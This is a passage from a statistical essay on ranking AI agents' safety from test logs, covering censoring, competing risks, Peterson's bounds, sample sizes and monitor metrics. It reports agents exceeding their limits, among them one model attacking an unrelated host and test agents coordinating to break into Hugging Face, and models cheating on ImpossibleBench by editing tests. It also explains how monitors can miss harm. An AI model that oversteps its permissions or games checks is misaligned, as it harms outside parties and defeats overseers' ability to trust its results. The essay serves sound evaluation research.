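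Suppose a monitor halts B's runs at random, at 5% of steps. If B's developer sells the monitor as part of B, its halts prevent harm for customers too, and the evaluator should count them as competing events. B's cumulative incidence by step 100 then falls from 6.3% to 1.7%, below A's 2.0%, so B ranks as safer. If the monitor is only part of the test software, customers will run B without it, and their risk is still 6.3%.

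That 6.3% would be difficult to estimate from the halted runs. Only about 2 in 1,000 would reach step 100, compared with 366 without the monitor, and a harmful run at that step would have a weight of about 170. The weights would also be wrong for a real monitor, which halts the runs that look most dangerous. The evaluator would need the monitor's scores and a random sample of runs, at every level of suspicion, that the monitor was not allowed to halt. A simpler option is to turn the monitor off and test B in an isolated environment.

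Test software can also keep a run going when the system would have stopped. Bouke describes an incident in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. If the command works in normal use, the run should have ended as a safe stop at the first attempt, and anything the model did afterwards happened in a situation users would not face.

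### How AI runs get cut short

**Step budgets.** A step budget that is the same for every run causes no problem up to its last step, but budgets that differ between tasks need more care. If easy tasks have 50 steps and hard tasks have 100, the logs contain nothing about easy tasks after step 50, and runs on hard tasks can't represent the missing steps of easy ones.

**Time limits.** Some of the evaluations that Bouke audited limit runs by time. With a limit of one hour, a system that takes 20 seconds per step can finish 180 steps, while one that takes a minute can finish only 60. The slower system may look safer just because it had fewer steps in which to do harm. Weights cannot correct this at a horizon of 100 steps, because none of the slower system's runs gets that far.

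The evaluator can compare the two systems at step 60, or measure the horizon in minutes. In minutes, the one-hour limit is the same for every run, so it censors no run before the hour ends. The ranking then reflects the risk per hour, which would suit an operator who also limits runs by time. A single system's speed can also vary between runs. If an agent in trouble keeps waiting for commands that hang, its troubled runs will reach fewer steps than its other runs before time runs out, and censoring will no longer be independent on the step scale.

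A run may stop because it has filled the model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. Agents fill it by reading long files or repeating failed attempts, so the runs that reach the limit probably differ from the rest. If the product also stops when its window is full, the stop is a competing event, like a crash. If the product instead summarizes the earlier conversation and continues, as some agents do, but the tested version does not, the stop is censoring.

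The missing steps may also be more dangerous than the observed ones. In *The Missing Boundary*, a study cited by Bouke, agents lost control in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits on their authority. Runs that never fill the window can't show how often this would happen.

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut or network failure, is close to ideal independent censoring. Deleting the interrupted runs would overstate the rate of harm, but treating them as censored at the time of the fault would not. If the agent caused the fault, for instance by filling the disk, the run is no longer comparable with those that continued. If the same fault would happen in normal use, the evaluator should count it as a breakdown.

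A fault may also change the task without ending the run. In one of Bouke's incidents, an Anthropic research model's assigned target expired after 24 hours. The model then compromised an unrelated host, and stopped its attack when it detected the mistake. An evaluator who discarded everything after the target expired would have missed the harm.

### Budgets that the agent knows about

An agent that knows how many steps it has left may behave differently near the end. According to Bouke, this does not invalidate an estimate of the risk at the tested budget, because the logs record what the agent does with that many steps. But the estimate doesn't carry over to another budget without a model of how the agent's behaviour depends on the steps remaining.

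Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm at each step, rising to 1% in the last five steps of its budget because it takes shortcuts to finish in time. If there are no competing events, its risk of causing harm over a full run is 9.1% with a budget of 50 steps and 13.5% with a budget of 100.

An evaluator with only the 100-step logs might estimate the risk of a 50-step budget by counting harm up to step 50. That gives 4.9%, about half the true figure, because the agent was not yet hurrying at step 50. With only the 50-step logs, the evaluator might assume that the next 50 steps would be like the first 50. That predicts a 17.3% risk for a 100-step budget, which is too high because it counts the final rush twice.

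Hiding the budget from the agent solves part of this problem. If the agent doesn't know when its run will end, its first 50 steps should be the same whether the budget is 50 or 100, so the 100-step logs give a valid estimate for a budget of 50. They can't be used this way for a budget of 200, because they don't include the later steps.

Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, 90 did not report whether the agent knew its budget. Readers therefore can't tell whether the results of those 90 apply to other budgets, and can't compare systems tested with different budgets. Bouke proposes testing agents with several budgets, both hidden and disclosed, and checking whether a model fitted to the results at some budgets predicts the harm at the others.

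### Safety drivers who take over

When a self-driving car is being tested, a safety driver takes control if the automated system seems about to make a mistake. The system's run therefore tends to stop just when a crash is most likely, so calm stretches of driving can't be used to estimate what would have happened after the stop.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes 1,493 crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and June 2025. In each case, the automated system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the data include crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. In one, the operator of a test vehicle took over and reversed away from a car that was backing towards it, but the car still hit the vehicle.

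Safety drivers had deliberately switched the system off in 28% of the 65 light-vehicle crashes reported for 2021 and 3% of the 434 reported for 2025. Much of the drop comes from the growth of driverless services, since the share of crashes with no safety driver rose from 5% to 89%. The data include only crashes that happened, so they can't show how many the drivers prevented. Espeland presents the figures as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

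Crashes that followed a takeover also look different from the others. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the test vehicle struck the other one in 8 of 24 crashes after a deliberate takeover, compared with 1 of 30 when the safety driver had left the system on. This may be because drivers took over when the system was about to hit something. But the numbers are small, and the drivers' steering may have caused some of the collisions.

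Whether a takeover counts as censoring again depends on what is being ranked. For a car that its owner must supervise, takeovers are part of normal use and count as competing events, although a trained safety driver may react faster than most owners. For a driverless taxi they are censoring, because the evaluator needs to know what the car would have done alone. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studies the takeovers themselves, analysing 308 of them, of which 209 began with the driver braking. It follows each case for at most three seconds while the car closes in on the vehicle ahead, and treats later takeovers as censored.

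Developers often fill in the missing part of a run by simulation. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Nuro estimates collision risk this way. Suppose a test car had the right of way, but its safety driver took over and let another car go first. In the simulation, the automated system stays in control and may drive on, creating a conflict that never occurred on the road.

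The other driver's recorded behavior cannot change in response to this new situation, so the method simulates a range of human reactions and weights each outcome by its probability. A single conflict might count as 0.2 of a collision with injuries and 0.3 of a collision with only property damage. When crashes are rare, adding these fractions over many conflicts provides more information than waiting for actual collisions.

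Simulation replaces the assumption of independent censoring with assumptions about how the car and other drivers would behave. Roy-Singh and colleagues tested their method on reconstructions of more than 300 real collisions and near-collisions, and it predicted the total number of collisions to within 1%. This supports their model of human reactions, but it is weaker evidence about what an automated car would have done after a takeover, because the test used the recorded movements of human road users.

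Evaluators of AI agents can often continue the real run instead of simulating the rest of it. If the test software saves the state of the environment when a human takes over, the same agent can resume from that point in an isolated copy. Suppose 5 of 1,000 runs do harm and a human takes over in another 40. If 12 of those 40 do harm when they resume, the estimated risk without human intervention is 1.7%, compared with 0.5% in the original logs. If the agent was using anything outside the test environment, such as a website or a person answering its messages, the evaluator still has to simulate it.

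## Can data show whether the failures are independent?

By step 100, 98% of system A's runs have broken down. To find A's net risk, an evaluator has to know what those runs would have done if they had kept going, but the logs stop at the breakdown. The earlier figure of 18.1% is based on the assumption that the broken-down runs would have done harm at the same rate, 0.2% per step, as the runs still going.

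This assumption could be wrong in either direction. If A tends to crash while rereading the same harmless files, its crashed runs were safer than the rest, and fixing the crashes will add less harm than the calculation predicts. If A crashes because it issues reckless commands, the crashed runs were more dangerous, and fixing the crashes will add more harm than predicted. Collecting more logs doesn't help distinguish these cases, because each run shows only which ending came first.

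### Three systems with the same logs

Statisticians imagine two times for every run. The harm time is the step at which the run would do harm if it could not break down, and the breakdown time is the step at which it would break down if it could not do harm. The log records only the earlier time. The net risk by step 100 is the share of runs with a harm time of 100 or less, including runs that broke down first. The two failures are independent if knowing a run's breakdown time would not help predict its harm time.

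Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that records of first failures cannot show whether the failures are independent. For any pattern of first failures, he constructs a model with independent failure times that reproduces it exactly. The model draws a separate time for each kind of failure, using the rate of that kind among cases that have not yet failed.

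For A, we draw a harm time with a 0.2% chance of harm at each step, and a breakdown time with a 9.82% chance of breakdown at each step. We use 9.82% because 9.8 of every 99.8 runs that escape harm at a step break down at that step. If we record whichever comes first and count ties as harm, the simulated logs match A's. The net risk in this model is 18.1%.

Models with dependent times can produce the same logs. If the runs that break down would never have done harm, however long they went on, the net risk is 2.0%, the same as the cumulative incidence. If every run that breaks down was one step away from doing harm, the net risk is almost 100%. An evaluator could not distinguish these three systems from their logs, even with a billion runs of each.

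Tsiatis gives an example with two diseases, where the probability of escaping the first until age *t*₁ and the second until age *t*₂ is

exp(−λ*t*₁ − μ*t*₂ − δ*t*₁*t*₂).

The last term makes the two failure times dependent. With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, 37% of individuals would reach age 10 if the first disease were the only cause of death. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives 14% even with unlimited data. Tsiatis also warns against treating a good fit as evidence of independence, as researchers sometimes do when an independent model reproduces the observed deaths well. An independent model that fits always exists, whether or not the failures are independent.

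Recorded characteristics of the cases, such as task length, can help, but only with further assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the negative result no longer holds for two standard families of survival model when such data are available. An evaluator who relies on this must assume that the characteristics affect the failure times as the chosen model specifies.

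### What the logs can rule out

The logs still set limits on the net risk. A run that did harm by step 100 would also have done so if breakdowns were impossible, so the net risk can't be lower than the cumulative incidence of harm. A run that reached step 100 unharmed would have done the same, so the net risk can't be higher than the share of runs that ended in any way. These are known as Peterson's bounds, after a 1976 paper. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, set them out as

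P(harm by *K*) ≤ net risk by *K* ≤ P(any ending by *K*).

| | Lowest possible net risk by step 100 | If independent | Highest possible net risk by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2.0% | 18.1% | almost 100% |
| System B | 6.3% | 9.5% | 63.4% |

The ranges overlap too much to rank the two systems by net risk from the logs alone. If harm always comes before breakdown within a step, B's upper limit falls slightly, to 63.1%, because a run that broke down at step 100 had already avoided harm at that step.

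The bounds are wide because so many runs broke down. If only 1% of each system's runs had broken down, each range would be at most one percentage point wide. Even that range can be too wide for a rare harm. If 0.1% of runs end in harm and 1% break down, the net risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%.

Assuming that the harm rate would be constant without breakdowns can narrow the range. Bedford and Meilijson make the same assumption about one cause of a machine's failure. If the observed failures also come at constant rates, as they do for A and B, the lowest rate consistent with the data is the one calculated by assuming independence. Treating time as continuous, as they do, we find that A's harm rate without breakdowns is between about 0.2% and 10% per step, and B's is between about 0.1% and 1%.

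If crashed runs were safer than average, the overall harm rate would fall over time as more runs joined the crashed group, which a constant rate rules out. With a constant rate, A's net risk would be at least about 18% and B's at least about 10%, though the ranges would still overlap. Bedford and Meilijson warn that engineers who treat the independence estimate as typical may be badly overconfident, because under the constant-rate assumption the component can be no more reliable than the estimate implies. We also can't tell from the logs whether an agent's harm rate would be constant without breakdowns.

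### Tasks that cannot be done

It is sometimes reasonable to assume independence. Bedford and Meilijson give the example of a component that stops when the public electricity supply fails, which has little to do with the component's condition. Preventive maintenance does depend on a part's condition, because a good engineer replaces parts that seem about to fail. An AI run that stops in a power cut is like the electricity example, while one that stops because the agent is in difficulty is more like preventive maintenance.

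A task that can't be completed within the permitted limits is an obvious shared cause of failures, because the agent may give up, crash after many retries, or try something outside those limits. Six of the 22 incidents that Bouke collected involved such tasks, and the reports on nine others don't show whether the task was possible. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible.

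The largest incident in Bouke's collection suggests how strong the effect may be. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested on their hacking skills had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. OpenAI named impossible tasks as one of the causes.

According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If *D* is the number of tasks discussed, the agents discussed 0.93*D* of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07*D* of the 700 solved ones. Bouke divides one share by the other:

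(0.93*D*/198) / (0.07*D*/700) ≈ 47.

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up in this forbidden coordination. The unknown *D* cancels out of this ratio. The ratio assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks, and rounding in the 93% alone means it could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. There are only 198 never-solved tasks, so *D* is at most 212, and the agents discussed no more than about 2% of the solved tasks.

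This ratio is per task. Agents may have spent many more steps on unsolved tasks, which would make the ratio of per-step rates smaller. Tasks that were never solved also weren't necessarily impossible, and discussing a task on the board is not the same as breaking into a company. More importantly for independence, the figures show only that overstepping was concentrated on certain tasks. They don't show that giving up was concentrated there too, and OpenAI said its models rarely gave up.

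If the same tasks do raise both rates, a calculation that ignores this may greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are impossible. The agent does harm at 0.4% of steps and gives up at 10% on these tasks, compared with 0.04% and 1% on the others. The two failures are independent within any given task. The net risk by step 100 is 33.0% on the impossible tasks and 3.9% on the others, or 18.5% on average. An evaluator who pools the logs and assumes independence gets only 6.4%, because most runs on impossible tasks end early and the pooled harm rate then mostly reflects the other tasks.

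The same problem makes it hard to judge progress against cancer. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) note in *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* that age-adjusted American death rates from cancer were about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while those from heart disease had fallen dramatically. Smoking, obesity and heavy drinking contribute to both diseases, so some of the people saved by better heart care may have been unusually likely to get cancer. This could hide real progress in treating cancer. Honoré and Lleras-Muney therefore calculated bounds on the cancer trend instead of assuming independence.

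For agents, it isn't even clear which tasks raise the rate of overstepping. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the source of the GPT-5 cheating figures that Bouke cites, found more cheating on impossible coding tasks whose original versions were easier. It suggests that an agent may need to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat. If hard tasks cause more breakdowns but less cheating, assuming independence leads to an overestimate of the net risk of cheating.

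Dependence doesn't always cause a large error in the ordinary estimate. In *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, Slud and Rubinstein (1983) compared that estimate with the truth in many artificial populations made up of groups with different risks. They found large errors only when other events removed many cases and the groups' rates of those events were strongly related to their rates of the event being studied. In one such population, true survival to a certain time was 40%. The ordinary estimate was 48% when the riskier groups also left observation faster, and 32% when they left more slowly. A's breakdown rate easily meets the first condition, so whether its error could be large depends on how closely its harm and breakdowns are related.

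### What repeated runs reveal

An evaluator can run an AI system on the same task many times, whereas a patient dies only once. If repeated runs show that some tasks produce many breakdowns and others few, the evaluator can group tasks by how often they produce breakdowns and calculate the net risk in each group. In the example with impossible tasks, this would give the correct 18.5%.

Repeated runs by one model on one task tend to end the same way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's time-horizon data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the share would have been about 60%.

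Zhao uses such agreement between runs to settle a dispute about how agents fail. METR plots the share of tasks that an agent completes against the time each task takes a human. Tasks that each have a constant failure rate could produce this curve, as long as some tasks have higher rates than others. Some analysts instead inferred from the curve's shape that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

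In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

*p* = exp[−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*],

where *Z* is the difficulty of the task, *s* sets the time scale, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Zhao proves that one run per task can't determine *k*. If the curve has METR's usual form,

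*S*(*t*) = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, every value of *k* from β upwards can produce it, given a suitable spread of difficulties.

Two runs per task provide the missing information. The probability that both succeed is *p*², or exp[−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*]. Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long, so the curve for two successes is the original curve with time stretched by that factor:

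P(both runs succeed) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) *t*).

With β = 0.8, for example, the agent completes half of the tasks at its time horizon whatever the value of *k*. If it attempts each of these tasks twice, it succeeds both times on 33% of them if *k* is 0.8, 36% if *k* is 1, and 43% if *k* is 2.

The result requires runs of the same task to be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and the spread of difficulty to be the same for short and long tasks. To interpret *k* as a change during a task, one must also assume that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Zhao lists five things that could distort the estimate:

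- correlation between runs, for instance because they shared a faulty server
- extra runs on some kinds of task
- a different mix of tasks at different lengths
- errors in the human times
- dropping tasks because of their results

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data and found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling failure rate. In the earlier release, the estimates for all five frontier models pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The results were weaker in the later release, where the same comparison showed a rising rate for three of five frontier models. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten models showed one. The evidence against a falling rate is therefore suggestive, and it depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. The identity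 behind it is easier to trust because it can be verified with one line of algebra.

Zhao's model has only success and failure. A model for ranking AI systems on harm would also have to allow for runs that break down. Repeated runs of each task could show whether harm and breakdown are related across tasks. For instance, an evaluator could check whether harm in one run is more common on tasks where a second run broke down early.

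But repeating a task doesn't show what would have happened next in a run that crashed. Suppose an agent keeps crashing after its tenth failed attempt to log in to a server. Its next step might have been to report the problem or to try a stolen password. If all of a thousand runs crashed at that point, the evaluator still wouldn't know which the agent would have done. Repeated runs don't narrow Peterson's bounds, because averaging each task's bounds over the whole set gives the same limits as before. Repeated runs can remove the dependence that comes from differences between tasks, but not any dependence within a single run.

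### Adding and removing endings

To learn what a run would have done if it had continued, an evaluator has to change how runs end. The evaluator can resume a run from a saved copy if a human took it over, or if it crashed and the fault has been repaired. An evaluator can also give the agent a new way to stop, as Zhong and colleagues did.

The main set has 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. In the version discussed here, each task's tests contradict one another. Models cheat by, for example, editing the tests or writing code that detects them. The standard instructions told models to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks by cheating.

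Zhong and colleagues then let the models submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and immediately ended the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Bouke suggests that GPT-5's rate fell because it stopped more often or because it tried to cheat less often, and a rough calculation shows how different these explanations are. The agents could make up to ten submissions per run. If GPT-5 had the same chance of cheating successfully at each one, a total of 54% would correspond to 7.5% per submission. If that chance stayed the same, GPT-5 would have to flag the task at about 75% of submissions to bring the total down to 9%. If it instead never used the flag but became more careful because of the new instructions, its chance of cheating successfully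 would have to fall to 0.9% per submission.

Counting the flags would distinguish these extremes, since GPT-5 would flag about 91% of its runs in the first case and none in the second. According to Bouke, however, the benchmark did not record flagging separately. Even a count might not be enough in a case between the two. Suppose GPT-5 immediately flagged 80 of 100 tasks and cheated on 9 of the other 20, or 45%, which is not far below the original 54%. GPT-5 may have flagged the tasks where it was most likely to cheat, or least likely, so comparing the two rates again relies on independence.

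Other results from ImpossibleBench make a change in attempts plausible. On a set of shorter programming problems, rewording the instructions alone reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. The instructions that came with the flag might have had a similar effect even if GPT-5 had never used it. An evaluator could test this with a third group of runs, in which the agent gets the same encouragement to report impossible tasks but reporting doesn't end the run. If cheating stayed near 54% in this group, ending the run would explain most of the reduction. The test would be imperfect, because an agent that must continue after reporting a problem may behave differently from one that never had the chance to report it.

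Zhong and colleagues also did something close to removing an ending when they compared runs that allowed only one submission with runs in which the agent could see which tests had failed and try again. Averaged over all the models, allowing retries raised cheating on the impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. If every submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have raised the total to 98%. Agents that had not cheated at the first submission were evidently much less likely to cheat at later ones. Part of the gap between 38% and 98% comes from averaging over models that cheat at very different rates, but an evaluator who applies the rate from before an ending to the steps after it can still be far wrong.

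### Trying different degrees of dependence

Where no such experiment is possible, an evaluator can calculate the net risk under several assumptions about the runs that broke down. Slud and Rubinstein express each assumption as a single number, ρ (rho). For AI runs, ρ is the harm rate that broken-down runs would have had if they had continued, divided by the rate among runs still going at the same step. If ρ is 1, the two rates are equal and the usual estimate is correct. If ρ is 0, the broken-down runs would never have done harm, which gives Peterson's lower bound. As ρ increases, the net risk approaches the upper bound.

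For constant rates, let *c* be the chance of breakdown at each step. The probability of doing no harm by step *K*, if breakdowns could not stop a run, is

(1 − *h*)^*K* + *c*[(1 − ρ*e*)^*K* − (1 − *h*)^*K*] / (*h* − ρ*e*).

The first part covers runs that would have neither broken down nor done harm by step *K*, and the second covers runs that would have broken down but done no harm. Subtracting their sum from 1 gives the net risk.

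| ρ | Net risk of A by step 100 | Net risk of B by step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 20.2% |

A's net risk depends much more on ρ than B's, because A's runs break down much earlier. If ρ is the same for both systems, A has the higher net risk whenever ρ is above about 0.31. But the two systems may break down for different reasons, so their values of ρ may differ. If B's breakdowns are independent of harm, A ranks as safer only if its ρ is below about 0.44. An evaluator who is confident that both values lie between 0.5 and 2 still can't be sure of the order, because A's net risk could be as low as 10.4% and B's as high as 12.5%.

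Slud and Rubinstein applied their method to 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating heart attacks as the event of interest and strokes and lung clots as the competing events. The general bounds put the share who would have escaped a fatal heart attack for 51 months between 17% and 43%. Limiting ρ to between 0.5 and 2 narrowed that range to 26% to 36%. The patients' survival times could not justify those limits. The researchers suggest basing them on known differences between the patients who leave observation and those who remain.

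An AI evaluator may be able to measure ρ instead. Suppose the evaluator restores 200 of A's crashed runs, repairs the faults, and lets the runs continue for their remaining steps, an average of about 90 per run. If ρ were 1, about 33 of the runs would cause harm. If only 12 do, ρ is about a third and A's net risk is about 8%, which is below B's 9.5% if B's breakdowns are independent of harm.

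## How many harmful events does a ranking need?

Only 12 of A's 200 restored runs were harmful. That is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 3% to 10%, which puts A's net risk between about 5% and 12%. B's net risk was 9.5%, so the experiment hasn't settled which system is more dangerous. Restoring more crashed runs would help, mainly by adding to the number of harmful runs behind the estimate.

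### Why harmless runs add so little

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. They had radiologists' ratings of normal and abnormal scans in mind, but the formula works equally well for harmless and harmful runs. With a true AUC of θ, *m* harmful runs and *n* harmless ones,

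SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − θ²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − θ²)] / (*mn*).

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random harmful runs both score higher than one random harmless run. *Q*₂ is the probability that one harmful run scores higher than two harmless ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that this makes little difference to the result, and suggest using *Q*₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and *Q*₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For an AUC of 0.75, the formula gives these errors:

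| Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.090 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.028 |

Each harmful run scores higher than some share of the harmless runs, and the AUC is the average of these shares. With ten harmful runs and 10,000 harmless ones, we know each share almost exactly, but we are averaging only ten of them. The shares have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the standard error of the AUC is about 0.28 divided by the square root of 10, or 0.09. An observed AUC of 0.75 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.93. The concordance index is about as uncertain, since it is nearly equal to the AUC when harm is rare.

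Comparing two predictors takes many more harmful runs. According to Hanley and McNeil's table, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.75 and 0.85, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes 136 harmful and 136 harmless runs for each predictor. By the same method, each predictor would still need about 95 harmful runs even if harmless runs were unlimited. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, getting 95 harmful runs takes about 95,000 runs in total.

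These numbers assume that each predictor scores a different set of runs. If both score the same runs, their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this. With ten harmful runs and two AUCs near 0.75, a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates would cut the standard error of the difference from 0.13 to 0.09.

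### When no run does harm

Suppose an evaluator sees no harm in 3,000 runs. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives a limit of 0.12%.

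The AUC and the concordance index are undefined for these 3,000 runs because none of the runs was harmful, so there are no pairs of harmful and harmless runs to compare. With one harmful run, the AUC could be computed, but its standard error would be about 0.28 if the true AUC were 0.75.

Ranking systems by their observed rates of harm can favor systems that have been tested less. If one system did no harm in 300 runs and another did harm once in 30,000, the first has the lower observed rate. But its true rate could be as high as 1%, while the upper limit for the second is about 0.016%.

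The limit of three divided by the number of runs also fails when the runs share tasks. Suppose a system does harm in a tenth of its runs on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, so its overall rate is 0.1%. In 3,000 runs on 3,000 different tasks, the chance of seeing no harm is 5%. If the evaluator instead runs each of 30 tasks 100 times, the chance is 74%, because the sample probably contains none of the dangerous tasks. After seeing no harm on those 30 tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that dangerous tasks make up less than about 10% of all tasks.

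### Telling two systems apart

For two systems with harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number of independent runs needed per system is

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Harm rates | Runs per system | Expected harmful runs, both systems |
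|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 71 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 71 |
| 1 and 1.5 in 1,000 | 78,400 | 196 |
| 2.0% and 6.3% (A and B) | 330 | 27 |

The first two rows need the same number of harmful runs, but the second needs ten times as many total runs to produce them. An evaluator can therefore plan a comparison by first deciding what ratio of harm rates matters. Detecting a doubling takes about 70 harmful runs, and detecting a 50% increase takes nearly 200.

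### How competing events thin the evidence

About 330 runs of each system are enough to rank A and B by cumulative incidence, but not by per-step harm rate. A's breakdowns reduce its harmful runs to about 20 per 1,000, compared with 181 if it never broke down. Detecting that A's per-step rate is twice B's would therefore take about 1,070 runs of each system, by the usual approximation for comparing two rates.

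The shortage of harmful events is worst late in the budget. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of A's runs are still going, compared with 60% of B's. An evaluator would need about 420 runs of B and 97,500 of A to expect ten harmful events in the second half of the budget.

Suppose A's harm rate rises from 0.2% to 2% per step after step 50, while its total chance of ending at a step stays at 10%. In 1,000 runs we would expect one late harmful event instead of 0.1, with a 36% chance of seeing none. A's cumulative incidence barely changes, from 2.0% to 2.1%, but if crashes are independent of harm, its net risk rises from 18% to 67%. An operator who leaves A as it is can ignore this difference, but it matters to a developer about to fix the crashes. Testing a copy of A with the crashes fixed would give the developer far more late steps than another thousand runs of the original.

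### What a high AUC hides in a monitor

Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs while raising false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. Harmless runs are so common that only 0.18% of the monitor's alarms are correct, compared with 95% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs.

If the monitor's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for harmful and harmless runs, its AUC is 0.98. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same 90% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%. The AUC would rise only from 0.98 to 0.9998, even though reviewers would have far fewer false alarms to check.

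Checking such a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless runs. At a rate of 0.009%, about 110,000 harmless runs would produce ten false alarms on average.

### The dispute over precision and recall

For rare events, some researchers prefer the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. The area under this curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that the ROC curve can mislead readers when harmless cases greatly outnumber harmful ones, because readers misinterpret a low false-alarm rate. Even a low rate, such as the 5% in the example above, can produce many false alarms when there are many harmless runs.

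Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the supposed weakness of the AUC is a misinterpretation, and that it is robust to imbalance. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, also reject the claim that AUPRC is generally better for rare events. They prove that, if *t* is the score of a random harmful run,

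AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*),

AUPRC = 1 − P(harmless) × average of [FPR(*t*) / P(score > *t*)].

FPR(*t*) is the share of harmless runs that score above *t*. The AUC gives every misplaced harmless run the same weight. The AUPRC divides by the share of all runs above the threshold, so a mistake near the top of the list lowers the AUPRC much more than one further down.

Suppose two monitors rank the same 10,000 runs, two of which are harmful. The first puts one harmful run at the top and the other below 2,000 harmless runs. The second puts both below 1,000 harmless runs. Each monitor ranks 2,000 pairs of harmful and harmless runs in the wrong order, so both have an AUC of 0.90, but the first has an AUPRC of 0.50 and the second about 0.0015. The first monitor is better for a reviewer who only has time for 100 runs, because one harmful run is in its top 100 and none are in the second's. If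 the reviewer has to find both harmful runs, the second is better, because this takes 1,002 runs instead of 2,002.

So AUPRC suits a monitor whose users will read only the top of the list, and rarity alone is not a reason to prefer it. When harm is rare, AUPRC also depends heavily on how single runs are ranked. If the first monitor's top harmful run had come second, its AUPRC would have halved to 0.25, while its AUC would have changed by 0.00005. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that an observed precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one when samples are small and strongly imbalanced.

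McDermott and colleagues also object that AUPRC can favour improvements on the group with the higher rate of positive cases, which matters when one monitor watches several systems. In one simulation, 5% of cases in one group and 1% in another were positive. The researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best version. Choosing by AUC raised the AUC in both groups, but choosing by AUPRC lowered it in the group with the lower positive rate. Their results on real data were mixed where the groups had similar rates. For A and B, selecting monitors by AUPRC could favour those that work best on B's runs, which more often end in harm.

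An evaluator who knows how many alarms people can review doesn't need either area. They can instead calculate the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches within that number of alarms, assuming the expected rate of harm.

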